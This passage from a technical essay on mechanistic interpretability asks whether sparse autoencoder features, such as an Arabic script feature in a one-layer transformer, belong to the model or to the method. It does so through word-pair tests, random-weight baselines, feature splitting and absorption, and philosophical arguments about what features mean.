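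The comparison was somewhat uneven because the correction was trained to keep predictions close to the original model's, while transcoders mainly learn to reconstruct outputs. A transcoder with the same kind of correction might have done better. Still, the result shows that a small number of strongly active neurons can preserve most of a prediction if the signal to later layers is suitably adjusted. So an analyst who ignores weak activations may miss less of the model's behaviour than one would expect from how often neurons are active.

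### Word pairs hidden in the neurons

Looking only at strong activations works less well for rare concepts, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found in a test where neurons at first seemed to do well. They used 113 classification tasks covering sentiment, computer code, language and other properties of text, and selected the units that best separated the two classes in each task. On average, neurons did at least as well as learned features in every model. With a single unit per task in Llama 3.1 8B, neurons did better than features from the smaller of two dictionaries on 79 tasks, equally well on 19 and worse on 15. The tasks on which neurons consistently did worse included those that involved recognising a particular pair of words.

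The researchers therefore built a larger test from 1,500 word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors". Each pair appeared at least 3,000 times in a billion tokens of web text. For each pair, they collected 1,600 examples that contained it and 1,600 near misses that contained only one of the two words in the right position. They then trained classifiers on the activity of a few units in one of the model's first six layers.

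The score was the AUC, the probability that a random example with the pair receives a higher value than a random near miss. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski report a mean AUC of 0.988 for neurons, which agrees with their results for classifiers that combined eight neurons. They also took the best single unit for each pair and checked whether the text that activated it most contained the pair.

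| Units | AUC with one unit | AUC with eight units | Top example contains the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.854–0.891 | 0.982–0.991 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, learned features | 0.964–0.988 | 0.988–0.996 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.946–0.960 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, learned features | 0.977–0.992 | 0.996–0.999 | 21.7% |

(The ranges cover the six layers.)

The word pairs are hidden in the neurons much as Arabic script was in the one-layer model. A few neurons together are enough to recognise a pair almost perfectly, and even one neuron does well above chance. But the example that activates the best neuron most strongly almost never contains the pair, so someone who labelled neurons by their strongest activations would have no reason to suspect that any of them helped to recognise the pair.

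The balanced test makes these neurons look more selective than they are in ordinary text, as it did for the German neuron. A neuron with an AUC of 0.87 might be active above some threshold on 79% of the examples with the pair and 21% of the near misses. In the test, where the two kinds are equally common, the pair would account for 79% of the neuron's active examples. If ordinary text contained 99 near misses for every occurrence of the pair, the pair would account for less than 4% of the active examples, even if the neuron responded to nothing besides the pair and the near misses. To become the neuron's top example, the pair would also have to activate it more strongly than anything else in the collection.

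The AUC and the top examples can also give quite different impressions of learned features. A simpler transcoder for Qwen 3 4B had an AUC similar to the one in the table, but only 2.6% of its top examples contained the pair. Unlike the simpler one, the transcoder in the table was also trained to reconstruct the layer's output from smaller parts of its dictionary. A dictionary can therefore hide a concept almost as thoroughly as neurons do, depending partly on how researchers trained it.

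The word-pair test measured only whether units contain the information, so it remains unproven that the model uses the concept. A classifier could succeed by combining one neuron that carries information about "social" with another that responds to "security", even if the model never treats the phrase as a single concept. For Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues removed the learned feature and saw the model's predictions change. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model represents the word pairs that its dictionary shows.

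They have more evidence that the model uses neurons for the concept "red". When they asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word "красное" ("red"), three neurons in layer 22 were active. One responds to "red" but also to "transparent" and to words about display and visibility. Another responds to various colour words and to "color" itself. The third responds to words that sound like "red", such as "ted" and "teddy". Ablation experiments and the circuit's connections indicated that the first two together help the model predict "red", although neither is specific to it.

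One transcoder did have features whose strongest examples contained only "red". One feature's output direction was mostly a mixture of the transparency and colour neurons, with smaller amounts of two others. Its cosine similarity with this mixture was 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the transparency neuron alone. Among that neuron's strongest activations, the "red" feature was active on a cluster separate from those for transparency and appearance. So the concept lies within a few neurons instead of hundreds, and an analyst who examined the right ones together could find it. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this evidence weak, since it comes from a single prompt, and the features in a second transcoder mostly copied the mixed neurons.

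Models with many more neurons may hide fewer word pairs. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only some of them. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 128 routed experts per layer with 704 neurons each, or about 90,000 neurons, compared with 10,240 in a layer of Gemma 3 4B. For 20.1% of the word pairs, the best neuron's top example contained the pair, close to the figure for Qwen's learned features. Routing may also contribute to this result, because it keeps many tokens away from each expert and could prevent some of the unrelated responses that would otherwise dominate a neuron's examples.

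### Training neurons to be easier to read

Researchers can also try to train models whose neurons are readable from the start. In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which only a small fraction of the weights are nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. They aimed to make the models' circuits small enough for people to follow.

This might discourage superposition because shared neurons can require more connections, as in the six-script code. With four shared neurons, each of the six readouts needs two connections, or 12 in total, while six dedicated neurons need only one connection per readout, or six in total. If connections are scarce and neurons are plentiful, it is more efficient to give each script its own neuron. Sparse activations don't have this effect, because they limit how many neurons can be active at once, not how many connections each neuron can have.

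Gao and colleagues extracted a circuit for a narrow task by removing as many units as they could while keeping the model's performance on the task high. Weight-sparse models needed fewer units than ordinary ones to perform equally well, and the circuits looked interpretable. A replication on three simple tasks mostly confirmed this difference in circuit size, though it was less clear on one task.

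The same replication cast doubt on whether the circuits describe what the models do. An automatic search for a small set of units that performs well can find a combination that works by itself but plays no such role in the complete model. One test searched for a circuit that followed a nonsense rule, in which the next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she". There is no reason for a model trained on normal text to contain a mechanism for the nonsense rule, so the search must have built one from parts that served other purposes.

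Another test used sentences about two people, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first. The search for circuits used only sentences in which the two people had different genders. When they had the same gender, the complete model was right 81% of the time, but many of the extracted circuits were almost always wrong. These circuits apparently relied on a shortcut, which was to choose the opposite of the second person's gender. The complete model can't have relied mainly on that shortcut, or it would have failed on these sentences too.

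A unit's meaning could also differ between an extracted circuit and the complete model. One unit in the output of an MLP layer distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the complete model, so a label based on the circuit would have been clear but wrong for the complete model.

This problem is less likely to affect the neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues, because their method scores each neuron within the complete model and doesn't search directly for a combination that performs well. The criticism of weight-sparse circuits is also about how the circuits are extracted, and the neurons in weight-sparse models could still be easier to interpret than ordinary ones. A fairer test would keep the models whole and interpret their neurons across the full range of activation, where neurons in ordinary models did worst.

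## Whether the hidden features belong to the model or to the method

The automatic search that extracted circuits from weight-sparse models could assemble a mechanism that the full models didn't have. Training a sparse autoencoder is also an automatic search, so it might produce features that the language model doesn't have. If the autoencoder created the Arabic script feature, then someone who noticed no Arabic in the one-layer model's neurons didn't overlook a feature of the model.

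The Arabic script feature might only reflect a regularity in the text. Arabic looks very different from the rest of the Pile, so Arabic tokens could produce a recurring pattern in the neurons' activations. The autoencoder could then return that pattern as a feature even if the model did nothing useful with it. Bricken and colleagues accept that this could happen in theory.

The activations on Arabic text might instead vary continuously, with no natural boundaries. The autoencoder would then divide them wherever doing so lowered its loss, and one with a dictionary of a different size would divide them differently. There would be no reason to treat one set of features, rather than another, as the model's own.

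If the feature is only a regularity in the text, the model doesn't use the concept. If the feature's boundaries are arbitrary, the model may still process Arabic differently from other text, but there is no single, well-defined Arabic feature to find.

### A model with shuffled weights

The main evidence that the model uses the feature is its effect on the next token, which the autoencoder never sees in training. Bricken and colleagues also tested what the text alone could produce. They shuffled the entries within each of the transformer's weight matrices, which kept the individual weights but removed the structure learned in training, and then trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations.

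Many of the resulting features were active on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of these. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens does.

Automatic scores didn't show this difference reliably. When Claude described each feature and used the description to predict its activity, the median score was higher for the shuffled model than for the trained one. Single-token features are very easy to describe, and the shuffled model had more of them. Its remaining features scored about as badly as neurons. But in the test of which tokens a feature promotes, median accuracy was 74% for the trained model and 50%, no better than guessing, for the shuffled one.

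*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described 100 learned features from each autoencoder, then used each description to predict which tokens would activate the feature. In the larger models, its predictions were about as accurate when the transformer had random weights as when it was trained. They were little better than chance when the researchers replaced every token's embedding with fresh random noise, so that the same token had a different embedding each time it appeared. A random transformer therefore seems to preserve enough information about which token it received for an autoencoder to find describable features.

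Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. This agrees with the 2023 finding that an untrained model yields mostly features for particular tokens. Heap and colleagues cite the 2023 study as showing that automatic scores can distinguish random from trained one-layer models, but only the scores from the test on promoted tokens did so.

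Single-token features are a particular concern for Arabic because the byte `\xd8` begins only characters from the Arabic block. A feature for that one token would be highly specific to Arabic script even in an untrained model. This can't explain the specificity of A/1/3450, because that feature is typically active on the last byte of a split letter, and those bytes also occur in other scripts. The feature must depend on earlier tokens too.

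This doesn't quite prove that training produced the feature, because attention with random weights also mixes in information from earlier tokens. But the dictionary for the shuffled model is public, so anyone can check whether it has a feature that follows Arabic script as closely as A/1/3450 does.

### Agreement between models and loss recovered

The Arabic script feature, A/1/3450, has a close counterpart in a second transformer. To see whether this was typical, Bricken and colleagues found the best match in the second model's dictionary for every feature in the first. The median correlation between matched features was 0.72. When they matched the two models' neurons in the same way, the median was 0.46.

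The search had 4,096 candidates for each feature but only 512 for each neuron, which favours the features somewhat. Still, the difference suggests that the two models represent many of the same things but mix them differently in their neurons. Like the Arabic match, this is stronger evidence that the features aren't accidents of one training run than that they don't simply reflect regularities in the text both models learned from.

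Comparing the features' effects helps with this, but their logit weights alone can be misleading. In the most extreme case, two features that respond to an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE had negatively correlated logit weights, even though their activation correlation was 0.98. Both strongly promoted the full stop that follows the abbreviation, and their weights for all other tokens looked like interference. The researchers therefore multiplied each feature's activation by its logit weight for the token that actually came next. By this measure, features that were active in the same places also tended to help predict the same tokens.

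Another test replaces the MLP layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. If $L$ is the model's normal loss, $L_0$ its loss with the activations set to zero, and $L_{\text{SAE}}$ its loss with the reconstruction, then the share of the layer's contribution that the dictionary recovers is

$$\frac{L_0 - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_0 - L} .$$

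For example, if the normal loss is 3 and setting the activations to zero raises it to 4, a reconstruction with a loss of 3.21 recovers 79%. The dictionary containing A/1/3450 recovered 79%, and the largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%.

These percentages probably make the dictionaries look more complete than they are. Setting the whole layer to zero may do unusual damage, which would make any reconstruction look good by comparison. Bricken and colleagues report that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer can reach similarly high percentages. A few common features may therefore provide most of the benefit, and the last 21% could require far more features than the first 79%.

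Overall loss also barely measures how well the dictionary captures a concept as rare as Arabic script. If the MLP layer helps as much on Arabic as on other text, a dictionary that lost all of that help on Arabic would lower the share recovered by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The reconstruction error could contain further information about Arabic that no learned feature represents.

### From one base64 feature to many

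The number of features for a context depends on the size of the dictionary. With a dictionary of 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, which seemed to be active on every token of a base64 string. They found three with 4,096 features and many more with 16,384, an effect they call feature splitting.

The three features reflect real distinctions. A/1/2357 fires more on letters, and A/1/2364 fires more on digits. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit token is never followed by another digit. A/1/2364 therefore promotes digits much less than A/1/2357 does.

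The third feature, A/1/1544, was harder to understand. The researchers noticed that it responded strongly to `ICAgICAg`, which is the base64 encoding of six spaces. They then decoded the strings that most activated each of the three features, and only those for A/1/1544 contained readable text. The researchers hadn't built the distinction between encoded text and other base64 strings into the autoencoder, so in this case it wasn't dividing the activations arbitrarily.

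But it is unclear where the splitting should stop. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model has a definite set of true features, many of them in tight clusters of similar directions. A small dictionary would then summarize each cluster, and a larger one would separate its members. They also consider that some features may form continuous families, which dictionaries could keep splitting indefinitely, so there would be no correct number of features.

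One of the researchers' larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond primarily to the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematics or physics. The L1 penalty could be responsible, since one feature for "the" in physics is sparser than separate features for the word and the subject. But the model could also benefit from the combined feature. The effects of separate features on the logits add up, so they can't single out words that are likely only after "the" in a physics text. The researchers think this second explanation is probably at least partly right.

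The phrase "the Arabic script feature" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the model has exactly one. A/1/3450 is the most active of several Arabic features in a dictionary of one size. When the researchers plotted the directions from the three smaller dictionaries together, the Arabic ones formed a cluster, as did the base64 ones. Measurements such as A/1/3450's 27 large coefficients describe one member of this cluster and might differ for another.

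The search for Arabic script in the neurons' top examples didn't use the dictionary, so its result holds whether the model has one Arabic feature or many.

### How one feature absorbs another

A dictionary can also leave unexpected gaps in a general feature. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "the word *short*" as two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. Both are present whenever the word is "short". An autoencoder with a unit for each would have an L1 penalty of 2. It could reconstruct the input equally well using one unit that points halfway between them, with strength $\sqrt{2}$, which would reduce the penalty to about 1.41. The "starts with S" unit then has to be inactive on "short", although it is active on other words beginning with S.

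*A is for Absorption* calls this feature absorption and demonstrates it in Gemma 2 2B. One learned feature was active on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. Ablating the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. When the researchers removed the part of its direction that pointed along "starts with S", ablating the rest had no significant effect, so the information about the first letter had moved into the "short" feature.

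They found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. No autoencoder had features that identified first letters as well as the linear probes they trained on labelled examples. Autoencoders with few active units tended to produce features that were specific but missed many examples, while those with many active units tended to produce features that missed fewer examples but were less specific.

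Absorption could explain why A/1/3450 is inactive on the Arabic prefix "al-", where A/1/3134 is active. The prefix is always in Arabic script, so the autoencoder could include the direction for the script in the prefix's feature and leave the general script feature off, as it can with "short". To check, researchers could remove the part of A/1/3134's direction that points along a probe for Arabic script, then test whether ablating the rest still affects the prediction of Arabic tokens.

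The division between first and last bytes reflects what the model has to predict next, so absorption isn't needed to explain it. Because of both kinds of gap, ablating A/1/3450 alone probably understates how much the model relies on recognizing Arabic.

### Random baselines

If autoencoders recover a model's features, they should do much better than dictionaries that are partly random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. One version fixed the directions at random values, another fixed the encoder weights, and both trained everything else. In a third version, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

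The table gives some of their results for Gemma. The editing test replaces feature values for one word, such as "Paris", with those for another, such as "Tokyo". A good edit changes the country that the model names but leaves other facts, such as the language, unchanged. (The two columns come from different autoencoder designs.)

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
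| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Random directions | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random encoder weights | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The version that kept directions near their random starting points came closest to full training. Its features were almost as easy to describe, with an average score of 0.88 compared with 0.90 for full training. But this version is less random than it sounds, because a direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it under this rule, and the encoder is free to learn when each unit should be active. The versions with completely fixed parts did noticeably worse on both measures in the table, though still better than one might expect.

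Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. The directions the autoencoders recovered were almost exclusively the most common ones.

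The autoencoder for the one-layer model found a feature that tracks Arabic script, which is so rare that the three weaker designs would have missed it if frequency alone decided which directions they recovered. The artificial test may therefore be harder than that case. Its data had 32 true directions per dimension, and they were unrelated to one another. The test still shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well with units that don't match the features that produced them.

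Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual evaluations rather than "a verdict against SAEs". The evidence for A/1/3450 meets a stricter standard than those evaluations. In one of their tests, the best single unit for a concept identified it with about 70% accuracy, whether the directions were trained or random. A unit with that accuracy might be active on 70% of Arabic tokens and 30% of all others. In ordinary text, only about 0.3% of its active tokens would be Arabic, compared with 81% for A/1/3450.

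### Testing features for false discoveries

A researcher who compares thousands of features with one concept will find some that correlate with it by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) limits such false discoveries with a statistical method called knockoffs. For each feature, the method generates an artificial counterpart that has the same correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the labels. A classifier then receives both, and a feature counts as a discovery only if the classifier relies on it more than on its knockoff by a large enough margin.

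Enkhbayar applied this to 512 highly active features from Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. The method selected 129 features, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

The second half of this conclusion doesn't follow. The test measures whether a feature adds information about sentiment in film reviews, and a feature can be real without doing so. A feature for commas would fail, as would an Arabic script feature, since these reviews are in English. A feature can also miss the threshold because the sample is too small to show its effect. The guarantee on false discoveries assumes that the knockoffs imitate the features' distribution well, but they are drawn from a normal distribution, which poorly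 fits features that are often exactly zero.

The method is still useful for a claim that a particular feature represents a particular concept, especially when someone has searched a large dictionary for that feature. The Arabic feature, A/1/3450, is unlikely to be a chance match because it tracks the script over 40 million tokens.

Some entries in a dictionary do seem to be artifacts. Bricken and colleagues found a group of extremely rare features, which in one dictionary were active on around one token in ten million. They could interpret almost none of these features and attribute them to the autoencoder's training. In Nanda's replication, more than half of the features belonged to a rare group, and nearly all of them had the same encoder direction. But the same direction appeared with different random seeds, so he suspected that it reflected something real in the model. A/1/3450 is active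 on roughly one token in a thousand, so it doesn't belong to such a group.

### Parts of the model or descriptions of it

Different training runs can also give different dictionaries for the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the autoencoder's random starting weights. For one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each had only 30% of their features in common. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty, the kind that found the Arabic feature, were more stable than a newer design. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model truly uses.

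Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or features are a convenient description. But they think the agreement between their two models suggests that features have some existence beyond a single model.

In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2026) argues against treating features as basic units of meaning. Features can add up to an activation vector, Grindrod argues, without being the parts of whatever the vector means. Grindrod compares this to printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Some columns would be interchangeable, and many words could be rebuilt from a shared stock of them, but two words that share a column needn't have any meaning in common.

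Grindrod acknowledges that people can often interpret learned features, unlike these columns, so he looks at what the features represent. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, the dictionary with the Arabic feature has four noticeably active features. One responds to forms of "grow" and is by far the most active, another responds to the ending "-ing", and the other two seem to reflect the word's role in the sentence. The "grow" feature contains nearly all of the word's meaning, so the dictionary hasn't broken that meaning down into simpler parts.

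Larger dictionaries can make this worse. A dictionary with five features might have one each for circle, square, red, blue and green. With six, an autoencoder could instead learn one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "blue circle", so that only one feature has to be active for each shape. These features are more specific, but they no longer represent the basic concepts.

Grindrod proposes reading features holistically, so that a feature gets its meaning from its similarity to other features and to words, as a word does in a network of related words. Because this meaning depends on which neighbours the feature has rather than on its exact coordinates, different spaces can represent the same meaning.

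A difficulty is that between any two directions there is always a third, so there could be infinitely many features. Grindrod replies that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between one for salt and one for air conditioning. This is plausible for such distant concepts, but less so for closely related features, such as those for "the" in neighbouring branches of mathematics.

The holistic view explains why A/1/3450 and the related features belong together even though none is the definitive Arabic feature, and why a dictionary of a different size can describe the same region with a different number of features. But the view concerns what features mean, so it doesn't establish whether a model uses them. That requires interventions such as ablation.

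### Which doubts affect the script features

The boundaries of the script features are as uncertain as those of any others. Because of splitting and absorption, it is unclear how many Arabic features the model has and where each one ends. Hebrew also has a companion feature for first bytes. Base64 is affected most, because the number of base64 features keeps increasing as the dictionary grows. DNA is affected least, because the 4,096-feature dictionary has only one feature for it.

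These doubts don't undermine the case that the neurons hide Arabic script. For that to be true, the model must treat Arabic distinctively and use the difference in its predictions, which the ablations support, but it doesn't have to contain a unit with exactly the boundaries of A/1/3450.

Researchers could also test whether the Arabic script feature belongs to the model without using a dictionary. They could label Arabic text by its Unicode characters, train a linear probe on the 512 neurons, remove the direction it finds, and see whether the model becomes worse at predicting Arabic. If it did, the evidence for the feature would not depend on the choice of dictionary size or L1 penalty.

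The doubts about automatic scores, random baselines and missing features mainly concern claims about whole dictionaries. They weaken the case for generalizing from four carefully tested features to the thousands that nobody has tested in the same way. The labels of those other features may rest on a readable list of examples and an automatic score, both of which a partly random dictionary can also produce.
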